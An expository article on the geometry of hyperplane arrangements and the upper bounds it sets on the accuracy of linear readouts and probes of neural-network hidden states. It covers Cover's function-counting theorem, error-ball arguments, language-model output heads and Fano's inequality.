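# Upper bounds on the accuracy of linear readouts from neural network hidden states

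## Hidden states, linear readouts and the cells that hyperplanes cut

A linear readout is a classifier that computes weighted sums of the activations inside a neural network and uses them to make a decision. In most networks that classify, the last layer is a linear readout of the layer before it. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, also train linear readouts, called probes, to test whether the activations carry particular information, such as the tense of a sentence. In both uses, the readout works in a space with a fixed number of dimensions. Each weighted sum splits this space along a flat boundary. A given number of boundaries can cut the space into only a limited number of pieces, and the readout can make no more distinctions than there are pieces. If a task needs more, the readout must get some cases wrong, however good the training. An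 accuracy ceiling is a proven limit of this kind on the share of correct answers.

The upper bounds depend on how many pieces m hyperplanes can cut a d-dimensional space into, a counting problem that geometers solved in the nineteenth century.

### The readout and its accuracy

In *Some Insights into the Geometry and Training of Neural Networks*, van den Berg (2016) describes each layer of a feedforward network as multiplying the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights, subtracting a vector of constants (the biases), and applying a nonlinear function to every entry. The hidden state is the vector of d numbers that one layer produces for one input. A common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

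A toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units is small enough to draw on paper. Let its hidden units compute

h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂).

The input (1, 3) then has the hidden state A = (1, 4), the input (1, 1) has B = (1, 2), and the input (4, −3) has C = (4, 1).

For a task with two classes, a linear readout computes w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, perhaps adds a bias b, and outputs "plus" or "minus" according to the sign. For a task with many classes, it has one row of weights per class. Each row produces a sum, called the logit of that class, and the readout picks the class with the largest logit. Many networks turn the logits into probabilities with a softmax function, which preserves their order, so the most probable class is still the one with the largest logit.

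Accuracy can mean the share of a fixed set of labeled hidden states that the readout gets right, or the probability that it is right about a fresh case from a distribution. Suppose the correct labels in the toy task are "plus" for A and C and "minus" for B, and the readout has no bias. No choice of weights gets all three right, because B = (7A + 2C)/15, so the readout's sum at B is positive whenever its sums at A and C are both positive. The best possible readout therefore gets two of the three right. Now suppose cases are drawn at random, with B appearing 90% of the time and A and C 5% each. The weights (1, −1) are right about B and C and wrong about A, so their accuracy is 95%. The maximum accuracy is therefore 67% on the fixed set and 95% on this distribution, even though the hidden states are the same.

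When each input has several labels, as when a readout must tag every object in a photograph, one must also choose between per-label and exact-match accuracy. Per-label accuracy is the fraction of labels that are correct, while exact-match accuracy is the fraction of inputs for which every label is correct (or, if the output is a ranking, every position). With k labels per input and a per-label error rate of e, exact-match accuracy is at least 1 − ke, which is a weak guarantee when k is large. For example, a readout that makes exactly one mistake on every input, with 100 labels per input, has 99% per-label accuracy and 0% exact-match accuracy.

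### Hyperplanes, arrangements and cells

A hyperplane is the set of points v in a d-dimensional space that satisfy one linear equation, α · v = a, where α is a fixed nonzero vector (the normal) and a is a number. It has one dimension fewer than the space, so it is a point on a line, a line in a plane, or a plane in three-dimensional space. If a = 0, the hyperplane passes through the origin. A finite set of hyperplanes is called an arrangement. An arrangement is central if all its hyperplanes pass through the origin and affine otherwise.

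Removing the hyperplanes from the space leaves connected pieces called cells. Stanley (2006) calls them regions in *An Introduction to Hyperplane Arrangements*, and other writers call them chambers. Every point off the hyperplanes has a sign pattern, which records the side of each hyperplane on which the point lies. Two points in the same cell share a pattern because a path between them inside the cell crosses no hyperplane. Conversely, if two points share a pattern, the straight segment between them stays on one side of every hyperplane, so both lie in the same cell. Counting cells is therefore the same as counting the sign patterns that occur. With m hyperplanes there are 2^m conceivable patterns, but few of them can occur in a low-dimensional space.

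The number of cells depends on how the hyperplanes lie, and coincidences reduce it. Hyperplanes are in general position when they have no coincidences beyond those the dimension forces. In Stanley's lectures, an affine arrangement is in general position if any p hyperplanes, with p no larger than d, meet in a flat of dimension d − p, and no more than d of them share a point. In the plane, this means that no two lines are parallel and no three pass through one point. A central arrangement with more than d hyperplanes cannot satisfy this definition, because all of them share the origin. It needs a weaker condition, and Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, require every d of the normal vectors to be linearly independent.

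### Counting the cells

Let R(m, d) be the number of cells into which m hyperplanes in general position divide d-dimensional space. Another hyperplane, H, splits each cell it crosses in two, so the number of cells grows by the number that H crosses.

That number can be read off H itself. The old hyperplanes cross H and cut it into pieces of its own. Each piece lies inside exactly one old cell and divides it. In the other direction, every old cell that H enters meets H in exactly one piece, because cells are convex. So H slices as many old cells as there are pieces on H. But H is a space of d − 1 dimensions, and the m old hyperplanes leave on it m flats of dimension d − 2, again in general position. The number of pieces is R(m, d − 1), and

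R(m + 1, d) = R(m, d) + R(m, d − 1).

With no hyperplanes there is one cell, and a space of dimension zero is a single point and hence one cell. From those starting values the recursion produces

R(m, d) = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of m, and is zero when i exceeds m. The check is Pascal's rule, C(m, i) + C(m, i − 1) = C(m + 1, i), applied term by term.

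The same argument shows that the formula is an upper bound for every arrangement, and that arrangements in general position attain it. Without general position, some of the old hyperplanes may be parallel to H and miss it, two of them may intersect H in the same flat, or the flats may not be in general position within H. In each case, the old hyperplanes divide H into at most R(m, d − 1) pieces.

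*On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks with piecewise linear activations* (Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio, 2013) works through the induction in the plane. A new line crosses m old lines at m different points, which divide it into m + 1 segments, and each segment cuts one cell in two. Two crossing lines make 4 cells, a third line adds 3 to make 7, and a fourth adds 4 to make 11. The formula gives the same counts, since 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 and 1 + 4 + 6 = 11.

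For central arrangements there is a shortcut. Take m hyperplanes through the origin, pick one of them, and slide a parallel copy of it off the origin. The other m − 1 hyperplanes cut this copy into an affine arrangement in d − 1 dimensions. Every cell of a central arrangement is a cone with its tip at the origin, so each cell on the copy's side of the chosen hyperplane meets the copy in exactly one piece. There are R(m − 1, d − 1) such cells. The cells on the far side are their mirror images through the origin, which doubles the count:

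2 × [C(m − 1, 0) + C(m − 1, 1) + … + C(m − 1, d − 1)].

Stanley states the step in reverse, as a rule that building a cone over an affine arrangement doubles its number of cells. In the plane the formula gives 2m, which matches the 2m wedges made by m lines through one point.

| Lines in the plane | Most cells, affine | Most cells, central |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 |
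| 4 | 11 | 8 |

When m is no larger than d, both formulas equal 2^m and every sign pattern occurs. For larger m, the number of cells soon falls far below 2^m, because for fixed d it grows only like m^d for affine arrangements and m^(d−1) for central ones. A hundred hyperplanes in ten dimensions cut the space into at most about 1.9 × 10¹³ cells, while there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible sign patterns.

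Cover and Efron credit the central count to Ludwig Schläfli, and its two- and three-dimensional cases to Jakob Steiner in 1826. Muirhead (1925), in *Note on Topics of regions separated by boundaries*, reached the affine count by much the same induction, starting with points on a line, then lines in a plane, and so on to higher dimensions. R. C. Buck published another elementary treatment in 1943. Zaslavsky (1975), in *Counting the faces of cut-up spaces*, proved a general theorem that gives the number of cells of any arrangement, in general position or not, from the way its hyperplanes intersect. This generality matters for neural networks because their construction often prevents their hyperplanes from being in general position.

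### Three spaces with an arrangement in each

A readout on top of a network involves inputs, hidden states and readout weights. Each has its own space, and hyperplanes appear in all three. The three cases differ in which quantities stay fixed and which vary. Fang and Serra (2026) draw a similar contrast for whole networks in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*: training keeps the inputs fixed and changes the parameters, while optimizing over a trained network keeps the parameters fixed and varies the inputs.

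| Space | What stays fixed | Each hyperplane is | Each cell is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout weights | the hidden states | a hidden state | a labeling of all the hidden states |
| Hidden states | the readout | a readout row, or a difference of two rows | an output |
| Inputs | the weights of the hidden units | a hidden unit | an activation pattern |

The labelings that a linear readout can produce on a given set of hidden states correspond to cells in the space of readout weights. For a fixed hidden state h, the readout's label changes where w · h = 0, which defines a hyperplane through the origin of weight space with h as its normal. A set of P hidden states gives P hyperplanes, and these cut the space into cells. Two weight vectors label the whole set alike exactly when they lie in the same cell. Wu and Santhanam (2019), in *Almost Uniform Sampling From Neural Networks*, state this correspondence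 as a theorem for a single neuron, which is the same object as a two-class readout.

In the toy network, A, B and C become the lines w₁ + 4w₂ = 0, w₁ + 2w₂ = 0 and 4w₁ + w₂ = 0. Three lines through the origin make six cells, but three hidden states have eight possible labelings. The two labelings without a cell are the one that failed earlier, "plus" for A and C and "minus" for B, and its opposite. Adding a bias makes both possible. The bias acts as a third weight attached to an activation that always equals 1, so the weight space gains a dimension and the arrangement stays central. Three planes through the origin, in general position, make 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8 cells. For example, the rule "plus if h₁ + h₂ − 4 is positive" separates A and C from B.

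The same induction also works directly on the points, without mentioning weight space. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, adds one point at a time and asks, for each way of separating the old points, whether a separating boundary could pass through the new one. If it could, shifting the boundary slightly puts the new point on either side, so one labeling becomes two. If not, the old labeling already determines the new label. This gives the same recursion as above. Watson, in *On partitions of N points*, considers the regions that hyperplanes cut together with the partitions of points that hyperplanes induce, and treats the connection between the two problems as something that needed explaining.

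The count includes every cell equally, regardless of size. Wu and Santhanam note that some cells can be arbitrarily small and correspondingly hard to find. A readout may therefore be able, in principle, to produce a labeling that training would hardly ever reach. This is one reason why ceilings derived from counting labelings are upper limits on accuracy rather than predictions of it.

When a trained network receives new inputs, its readout stays fixed while its hidden state varies. We can then ask how many different outputs the readout can produce. If the readout assigns k separate yes-or-no labels, each of its k rows defines a hyperplane in the space of hidden states where the corresponding label changes. These hyperplanes divide the space into cells, and each cell corresponds to one complete set of labels.

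If the readout compares logits, the relevant boundaries are where two classes tie, so their normals are differences between rows of the weight matrix. With three classes in the toy network whose logits are h₁, h₂ and the constant 3, the ties lie along the lines h₁ = h₂, h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 3. Hidden state A has logits 1, 4 and 3, so the readout assigns it to the second class. It assigns B to the third class and C to the first.

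These three lines all pass through the point (3, 3), because wherever the first class ties with the second and the second with the third, the first also ties with the third. The lines therefore cut the plane into six cells, one for each possible ranking of the three classes, whereas three lines in general position would cut it into seven. Stanley's lectures treat the n-coordinate version of this example, the braid arrangement, whose hyperplanes are the ties between pairs of coordinates and whose n! cells correspond to the n! orderings. When the logits are computed from a low-dimensional hidden state, some orderings may be impossible. Cover studied this case in work on linearly inducible orderings, where hyperplanes defined by the differences between vectors divide space into cones, one for each ordering that a direction can induce. If the vectors are the readout rows and the direction is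 the hidden state, this is a readout without biases.

A cell in such an arrangement determines more than the winning class. In the toy network, two cells rank the first class highest and differ only in which class comes second. The number of possible outputs therefore depends on whether the task requires the winner, a few leading classes or a full ranking, and an accuracy bound based on counting outputs must specify which.

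**Inputs.** The last arrangement shows how finely the hidden units divide the space of inputs, and it involves no readout. Pascanu and colleagues describe a ReLU unit in the first hidden layer as having two modes, off (output zero) and on (output equal to its weighted sum), separated by a hyperplane in input space. A cell is a set of inputs that switch on the same units, and the list of those units is the activation pattern. Because of the biases, these hyperplanes generally don't pass through the origin, so the affine formula applies, with the number of input variables as the dimension. In Fang and Serra's example with two input variables and five hidden units, the lines divide the unit square into 12 pieces. Five lines can divide the whole plane into up to 16.

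Only the first hidden layer cuts the input space with hyperplanes. A unit in a later layer has a flat boundary in the space of the activations it receives, but that boundary usually bends in the input space.

The toy network has two such lines, x₁ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 0, which form four cells. The inputs behind A, B and C all lie in the cell where both units are on. The hidden state still varies between inputs there, so a readout can give them different answers. Where only the first unit is on, the hidden state is (x₁, 0), which does not depend on x₂. Where both are off, every input has the hidden state (0, 0), so any readout must give them all the same answer. If the units were switches with outputs 0 and 1, the hidden state would be just the activation pattern, and a readout would have to give the same answer to every input within any of the four cells. Ceilings that come from activation patterns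 therefore depend heavily on the kind of unit, whereas the other two counts do not.

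## How many labelings a trained readout can realise

Training a linear readout on a fixed set of hidden states can produce at most as many labelings as there are cells in the space of readout weights. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, used this number to measure the capacity of a classifier. One more step gives an upper bound on accuracy.

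### Cover's function-counting theorem

Take P hidden states in general position and a readout with d weights and no bias. By the count for central arrangements, the number of labelings, out of 2^P, that some choice of weights gets entirely right is

L(P, d) = 2 × [C(P − 1, 0) + C(P − 1, 1) + … + C(P − 1, d − 1)].

Such a labeling is linearly separable. The formula depends only on P and d, so a trained network's hidden states allow exactly as many separable labelings as random vectors do, provided both sets are in general position.

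Dividing L(P, d) by 2^P gives the share of labelings that are separable, which equals the probability that P − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce at most d − 1 heads. If P is no larger than d, P − 1 tosses cannot produce more than d − 1 heads, so every labeling is separable. If P = 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses, so exactly one of the two sides comes up at most d − 1 times. Heads and tails are equally likely to be that side, so the share is one half.

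Coin tossing also explains why two examples per weight is a natural measure of capacity. An earlier technical report, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964), considers adding randomly labeled points one at a time until no readout can separate them. The largest number of points that remains separable has the same distribution as the number of tosses needed to get d heads, which averages 2d.

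When d is large, the share of labelings that are separable drops abruptly from almost all to almost none as the load α = P/d passes 2. Orhan's normal approximation to this share is Φ((2d − P)/√P), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 1,000 weights, about 98.9% of labelings are separable when P = 1,900, and about 1.5% when P = 2,100.

For four points in the plane, no three of them on a line, and a readout with three weights, one of them a bias (d = 3), the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labelings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two labelings that have no cell are those with one diagonal "plus" and the other "minus". The diagonals share a midpoint, where the readout's sum would have to be both positive and negative. Three weights are still enough to fit any three of the corners, so the best accuracy on these two labelings is 3/4.

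The theorem depends on the number of adjustable weights and does not require the boundary to be flat in the original space. Cover's 1964 report applies it to spheres, quadric surfaces and any other family of boundaries that is linear in its parameters. A probe on ten activations with a bias has 11 weights and a capacity of 22 examples. Adding all squares and pairwise products of the activations as inputs raises these to 66 weights and 132 examples.

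A readout that fits its training points perfectly may still leave the classes of new points largely undetermined. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if some boundaries that fit the old points put it in one class and others put it in the other. For a readout with no bias and random labels that happen to be separable, the probability of ambiguity is a ratio of the same cell counts, L(P, d − 1)/L(P, d). In high dimensions this ratio is close to 1 up to a load of α = 2, then falls as 1/(α − 1), reaching one in three at α = 4.

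### From a count of labelings to a ceiling on accuracy

Above a load of 2, a readout must make at least one error on almost every labeling. This is a weak limit on accuracy, since one error in ten thousand hardly matters. For a stronger limit, we need to know how many labelings a readout can fit approximately.

*On Reliable Computation with Formal Neurons* (Venkatesh and Psaltis, 1992) uses a counting argument to bound how much tolerating errors increases the number of examples a single neuron can handle. There was some reason to expect a large increase, because the number of ways to choose which examples to get wrong grows exponentially with the number of examples, P.

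Suppose a readout may get up to a fraction ε of the P labels wrong. A labeling is then within reach if it differs in at most εP places from the labeling of some cell. Each cell thus covers an "error ball", which contains its own labeling and all labelings within εP errors of it. The size of the ball is

B = C(P, 0) + C(P, 1) + … + C(P, εP),

with εP rounded down. All the cells together cover at most L(P, d) × B labelings. If this product is far below 2^P, most labelings lie outside every ball, and no choice of weights can fit them with so few errors.

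For example, 20 hidden states and two weights give 40 cells. The ball of labelings within two errors of a cell's labeling contains 1 + 20 + 190 = 211, so the 40 balls cover at most 8,440 of the 1,048,576 possible labelings, or 0.8%. On at least 99.2% of labelings, then, the best readout makes at least three errors and is at most 85% accurate.

For large P, a standard estimate replaces the sums of binomial coefficients. It uses the binary entropy

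H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which measures in bits the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability p. It rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1/2. The size of the ball is at most 2^(P·H(ε)) for ε up to 1/2. The number of cells is a sum of the same kind, and for α ≥ 2 it is at most 2 × 2^(P·H(1/α)). The share of labelings within reach is therefore at most

2 × 2^(P·[H(ε) + H(1/α) − 1]).

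If H(ε) + H(1/α) is less than 1, this share shrinks exponentially as P grows. For all but a vanishing share of labelings, the error rate must therefore satisfy, in the limit of large P,

H(ε) + H(1/α) ≥ 1.

At α = 4, H(1/4) is 0.811, so H(ε) must be at least 0.189. The error rate is therefore at least 2.9%, and accuracy is at most about 97.1%. At α = 10, H(1/10) is 0.469, so H(ε) must be at least 0.531 and accuracy is at most about 87.9%. Labelings that allow even slightly higher accuracy are extremely rare. With 10,000 hidden states and 2,500 weights (α = 4), a readout can reach 98% accuracy on fewer than one labeling in 10^141.

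Venkatesh and Psaltis also prove a lower bound on accuracy. A linear readout can nearly always fit the labels of slightly fewer than 2d randomly chosen hidden states perfectly. The remaining labels are not used in the fit, so the readout gets about half of them right by chance, and its overall accuracy is close to 1/2 + 1/α.

| Load α | Floor for random labels | Error-ball ceiling |
|---|---|---|
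| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 83.3% | 99.0% |
| 4 | 75.0% | 97.1% |
| 5 | 70.0% | 95.2% |
| 10 | 60.0% | 87.9% |
| 20 | 55.0% | 80.4% |
| 100 | 51.0% | 66.6% |

The gap between the columns is wide, partly because the counting argument ignores overlap between the error balls. Two cells on either side of a single hyperplane differ in only one label, so their balls share many labelings, and together the balls cover far fewer than L(P, d) × B. The true best accuracy on random points lies between the two columns. Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues listed an exact and rigorous account of it as an open problem in *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2024).

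The ceiling applies to most labelings but does not limit the accuracy on any particular one. For instance, if each hidden state is labeled by the sign of its first activation, a readout with a single nonzero weight is 100% accurate at any load. The labels that interest researchers, such as the tense of a sentence, are not random draws from the 2^P possibilities. Hidden states with the same label often lie close together, an effect that Cover's 1964 report names but leaves out of its analysis. A probe can therefore reach 99% accuracy at a load of 10 without contradicting any theorem, because its labeling is one of the rare ones that a linear readout can fit.

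The points can be random instead of the labels. Venkatesh and Psaltis fix the labels and draw the points from a distribution that is symmetric under reflection through the origin. For a readout without a bias, reflecting a point has the same effect as flipping its label, so the same ceiling holds with high probability for any fixed labeling. This result helps little with a trained network, because training relates the hidden states to the labels.

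### More than two classes

A readout with K classes has dK weights, and its predictions depend only on how its logits compare. Each hidden state gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs of logits to compare, so P hidden states give P·K(K − 1)/2 comparisons. The result of each comparison changes across a hyperplane through the origin in the dK-dimensional weight space.

These hyperplanes are not in general position, because the ties between logits depend on one another. Cover's formula is still an upper bound, but a simpler bound is easier to handle here. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, use a special case of a theorem by Warren: m hyperplanes in a space of D dimensions, with m at least D, form at most (2em/D)^D cells, where e is about 2.718. The bound holds for every arrangement. Inserting m = P·K(K − 1)/2 and D = dK gives at most

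(e(K − 1)P/d)^(dK)

labelings, out of K^P conceivable ones.

This overcounts, because many rankings of the classes have the same winner, but overcounting is harmless in an upper bound.

The error-ball argument now carries over with one change. A wrong label can take any of K − 1 values, so a ball contains at most 2^(P·[H(ε) + ε log₂(K − 1)]) labelings, for error rates up to that of random guessing. Most labelings can therefore be fitted only if

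H(ε) + ε log₂(K − 1) + (dK/P) log₂(e(K − 1)P/d) ≥ log₂ K.

With ten classes and 100 hidden states per activation, the upper bound on accuracy is about 61%, compared with 10% for random guessing. Below about 28 hidden states per activation, the inequality holds even with no errors, so it does not limit accuracy.

Part of the slack comes from redundant weights. Adding the same vector to every row shifts all the logits equally and changes no decision, so one row can be set to zero. This leaves d(K − 1) effective weights and lowers the ceiling in the example to about 58.5%.

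### How many sets of likely tokens an output head can store

Zucchet and colleagues apply this count to the output head of a language model, the linear readout that turns the last hidden state into a logit for every token, or word fragment, in the vocabulary. Text often has several plausible continuations, so a good head must pick out a set of tokens rather than a single one. In their setup, each of P contexts has its own set of k equally likely next tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of V tokens. The head stores a context if it gives those k tokens the k largest logits. They prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no head can store many more than dV/k contexts.

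The proof uses the fact that the set of the k largest logits depends only on comparisons between pairs of logits. There are PV(V − 1)/2 comparisons, each linear in the dV weights. A stored context needs every logit in the set to be strictly larger than every logit outside it, so a small change to the weights can break any remaining ties without losing the context. The proof can therefore assume there are no ties.

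By Warren's bound, the head can then produce at most (ePV/d)^(dV) different collections of top-k sets, whatever the hidden states are. The result therefore covers every network below the head, as long as the hidden states do not depend on the random target sets.

The last step compares this number with the number of possible targets. Each context has C(V, k) possible sets, so there are C(V, k)^P equally likely collections. The probability that some head stores all of them is at most

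(ePV/d)^(dV) / C(V, k)^P.

The probability that storage succeeds is small once P·log C(V, k) clearly exceeds dV·log(ePV/d). This happens for large enough P, the number of contexts, because the left side grows linearly in P and the right side only logarithmically. Solving for P, storage fails with high probability once P exceeds a constant times dV·log(dV)/log C(V, k). When k is much smaller than V, log C(V, k) is roughly k·log(V/k), so the threshold is about dV/k, ignoring logarithmic factors.

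For a head with d = V = 128, the two sides are equal at about 39,000 contexts for k = 1, 10,400 for k = 4 and 3,200 for k = 16, so increasing k from 1 to 16 reduces the limit by a factor of about twelve. The limit is lowest at k = V/2, where it is proportional to d instead of dV, up to logarithmic factors. It rises again for larger k, because identifying the k tokens in a set also identifies the V − k tokens outside it.

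A simple construction comes within logarithmic factors of this limit. For random hidden states of length 1, Zucchet and colleagues build the weight matrix by multiplying each context's target logits by its hidden state and adding up the results. When the head receives one of these hidden states, that context's own term gives the right logits and the other terms add noise. The noise has variance of about Pk/(dV), so the right tokens keep the highest logits as long as P is well below dV/k. The bound therefore has the right dependence on d, V and k, although trained heads in their simulations store fewer contexts than the counts above allow.

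The theorem concerns heads that get every context right. Allowing errors leads back to error balls, and to a ceiling on exact-match accuracy. If a head gets a share a of the contexts right, the wrong ones can have any target sets at all, and there are at most 2^P ways to choose which contexts are wrong. For most collections of targets this gives

a·log₂ C(V, k) ≤ 1 + (dV/P)·log₂(ePV/d).

In the example with d = V = 128 and k = 4, a head applied to 100,000 contexts can get at most about 17% of the sets exactly right.

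### Counting bits in place of cells

A cruder ceiling needs no geometry. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, derive it for probes of language models, to argue that a probe with few trainable parameters could not reach high accuracy on a complex task by itself. They assume that the labels of N training examples are independent fair coin tosses, about which the model holds no information, and that the probe's trainable parameters can hold at most B bits. Then the expected training accuracy is at most

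1/2 + √((ln 2 / 2) · B/N).

The labels contain N bits of uncertainty. The probe's predictions contain no more information about the labels than its parameters do, which is at most B bits, so at least N − B bits of uncertainty remain once the predictions are known. A prediction with error rate ε leaves at most H(ε) bits of uncertainty about its label. Because H is concave, averaging over the examples gives H(ε) ≥ 1 − B/N, where ε is now the average error rate. Pinsker's inequality then gives the formula with the square root.

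The step before the square root has the same form as the error-ball ceiling. On fixed hidden states, a linear readout can produce only L(P, d) different sets of predictions, which carry at most log₂ L(P, d) bits, or about P·H(1/α). Replacing B with this number gives H(ε) ≥ 1 − H(1/α) again, now for the average accuracy over all labelings. The ceiling of Zhang and colleagues is cruder mainly because it counts the bits a weight can store, while counting cells gives the number of those bits that can affect the labels.

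The difference is large at moderate loads. The cell count allows about 4.7 useful bits per weight at α = 10 and 8.1 at α = 100. If every weight counts for 16 bits, the square-root formula gives more than 100% at α = 10, so it sets no limit there. At α = 100 it gives 73.5%, compared with the error-ball ceiling of 66.6%. The limited precision of the weights becomes the stronger constraint only at loads above roughly 24,000, where the cell count allows more than 16 bits per weight.

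The square-root formula gives a ceiling below 100% only if the parameters hold less than about 0.72 bits per example. Zhang and colleagues use 20,000 training examples for their logic puzzles, so the threshold is about 14,400 bits, or 900 weights of 16 bits. The hidden state of Qwen2.5-7B, the main model family they probe, has 3,584 activations, so at 16 bits per weight even the linear part of a two-class probe exceeds the threshold. The cell count gives a ceiling of about 94% for the linear part alone. Their full probe also trains some of the model's input embeddings, which neither calculation includes. Any such ceiling applies to random labels, so what a high training accuracy shows about a model depends on whether the real labels resemble random ones.

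### When the hidden state lacks the answer

The inequality that relates remaining uncertainty to error rate is due to Robert Fano, and it also gives a ceiling of a different kind. Suppose cases come from a distribution and each has one of K labels. Let U be the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the label when the hidden state is known. Fano's inequality is

U ≤ H(ε) + ε log₂(K − 1).

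To identify the label from a readout's guess, we must learn whether the guess is right, which takes H(ε) bits on average. In the fraction ε of cases where it is wrong, we must also learn which of the other K − 1 labels is correct. The right-hand side is the same expression that gave the size of an error ball with K classes.

The inequality sets the same limit for any readout, whether it is a linear probe, a deep network or a lookup table. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, use it to limit how often any decoder can recover a speaker's intended meaning from any representation of an utterance, including the hidden states of a language model. The uncertainty in their theorem consists of ambiguity that remains even with the full context and ambiguity that the context would resolve but the words alone do not. Processing the utterance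 cannot reduce either part, so neither a larger model nor a better probe can raise the limit.

The gap between the upper bound from Fano's inequality and the best possible accuracy depends on how the uncertainty is distributed. If four meanings are equally likely given the hidden state, U is 2 bits and the bound is 25%, which guessing achieves. If the hidden state always narrows four meanings down to two equally likely ones, U is 1 bit and the bound is 81%, but the best possible accuracy is 50%.

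Cell counts can limit accuracy when Fano's inequality does not, and vice versa. On a fixed training set in which all hidden states are distinct, the hidden state determines the label, so U is zero and Fano's inequality allows 100% accuracy. A lookup table would reach 100%, but a linear readout at a load of 10 cannot do so for most labelings. If inputs with different labels share one hidden state, as they may in the toy network when both units are off, no readout can tell them apart, even if it is nonlinear or has more weights.

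## How many different outputs a fixed readout can produce

A readout's weights stay fixed after training. Suppose the network below the readout computes the correct answer for every input and can produce any hidden state. The hidden state can then carry the answer, so Fano's inequality sets no limit on accuracy. But there may be some answers that no hidden state makes the readout output, and the readout will be wrong on every input with one of those answers.

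### The exact-match ceiling

If the hyperplanes of a readout cut the hidden space into R cells, the readout can produce at most R different outputs. It can match the correct output exactly only if that output is among them. Exact-match accuracy is therefore at most the total probability of the R most frequent correct outputs.

A linear readout that predicts ten yes/no labels from three activations has ten rows, each defining a plane in activation space. With biases, these planes divide the space into at most 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 cells, and the readout gives the same output throughout each cell. If the labels are independent and each is "yes" half the time, their 1,024 combinations are equally likely, so exact-match accuracy is at most 176/1,024, or 17.2%. Without biases, there are at most 2 × (1 + 9 + 36) = 92 cells, and the limit is 9.0%. Both limits hold for any amount of training data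 and any network depth.

| Activations | Ceiling with biases | Ceiling without biases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 62.3% | 50.0% |
| 7 | 94.5% | 91.0% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

With ten labels, five activations and no biases, the readout reaches exactly half of the combinations. This is Cover's result for 2d points and d weights, with labels in place of points. As in Cover's case, the fraction reached drops abruptly around one half with many labels and activations. With 1,000 labels and no biases, the readout reaches half of the combinations with 500 activations and about 0.08% with 450.

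The hyperplanes must be in general position to attain the ceiling, since otherwise they form fewer cells. The network must also be able to reach every cell, and its last layer may prevent this. ReLU units never produce negative activations, so any cell entirely outside the nonnegative region stays empty. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) without biases make four cells, but a layer of ReLU units can reach only the one where both labels are "plus". A network that rescales every hidden state to length 1 can still reach every cell of a central arrangement, because those cells are cones, but it may miss cells of an affine arrangement.

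The cells must also belong to the most frequent outputs. This always holds for ten evenly split labels, since all combinations are equally frequent, but it may be impossible when the frequencies are unequal. Suppose each label is "plus" only 10% of the time. The 176 most frequent combinations are then those with at most three "plus" labels, and together they cover 98.7% of inputs. But no arrangement of ten planes has these combinations as its cells. Eight cells meet at any point where three planes meet. These cells have every combination of those three labels and agree on the other seven. One of the eight has all three labels "plus", so the other seven labels would have to be "minus". The cell where all ten labels are "minus" would then have a corner at each of the 120 points where three planes meet. A polyhedron with ten faces has at most 16 corners, so the best possible accuracy is below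 98.7%.

The ceiling on per-label accuracy is much higher. In the evenly split example with biases, each of the 176 reachable combinations has ten neighbors that differ from it in one label, so by count alone, all the other 848 combinations could be one label away from a reachable one. The readout would then make 848/1,024 = 0.83 errors per input on average, a per-label accuracy of 91.7%. No readout can do better than this, and the true maximum is lower because some reachable combinations share neighbors.

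### Reading k concepts in every combination

A readout that gets every combination of k yes/no concepts right needs 2^k cells. The affine count equals 2^k only when d is at least k, because the sum is missing its last terms when d is smaller. So the hidden state needs at least k activations.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves the same bound for concepts with any number of values, such as the shape, size and color of an object in an image. The readout has one row for each value of each concept, and for each concept it picks the value with the largest logit. The proof uses only two values of each concept, whose logits are equal on one hyperplane. This gives k hyperplanes and 2^k combinations, as in the yes/no case, so d must be at least k.

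The number of activations needed does not depend on the number of values per concept, because one activation can represent many values. Suppose an activation equals the value c of a concept, numbered from 1 to n, and the row for value j has a weight of 2j on that activation and a bias of −j². The logit for j is then 2jc − j², which equals c² − (j − c)² and is largest at j = c. For c = 2 and three possible values, the logits are 3, 4 and 3. With one such activation per concept, k activations are enough for all n^k combinations, so the bound is tight.

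This construction requires logits that vary with the input. Uselis and colleagues study an ideal case in which each logit instead takes one fixed value whenever its concept value is present and another whenever it is absent. They show that d must then be at least 1 + k(n − 1). For ten concepts with five values each, that means at least 41 activations, compared with 10 for the construction above.

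The condition d ≥ k is necessary for perfect accuracy, but accuracy falls slowly as d drops just below k. With biases and k − 1 activations, a readout can produce all but one of the 2^k combinations. Layers in large models have thousands of activations, so they can meet the condition even when k is large. The condition matters more when a researcher restricts a probe to a few directions and uses it to recover many independent properties at once.

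### One class out of many

A readout that picks one of K classes needs only K different outputs, and counting outputs sets no limit on K once the hidden state has two activations. If the K rows of weights lie at different points on the unit circle, the logit of a class is the length of the hidden state times the cosine of the angle between the hidden state and that class's row. A hidden state that points along a class's row gives that class the largest logit, so the readout picks each class in some wedge of the plane. In principle, two activations are therefore enough to choose among 50,000 tokens.

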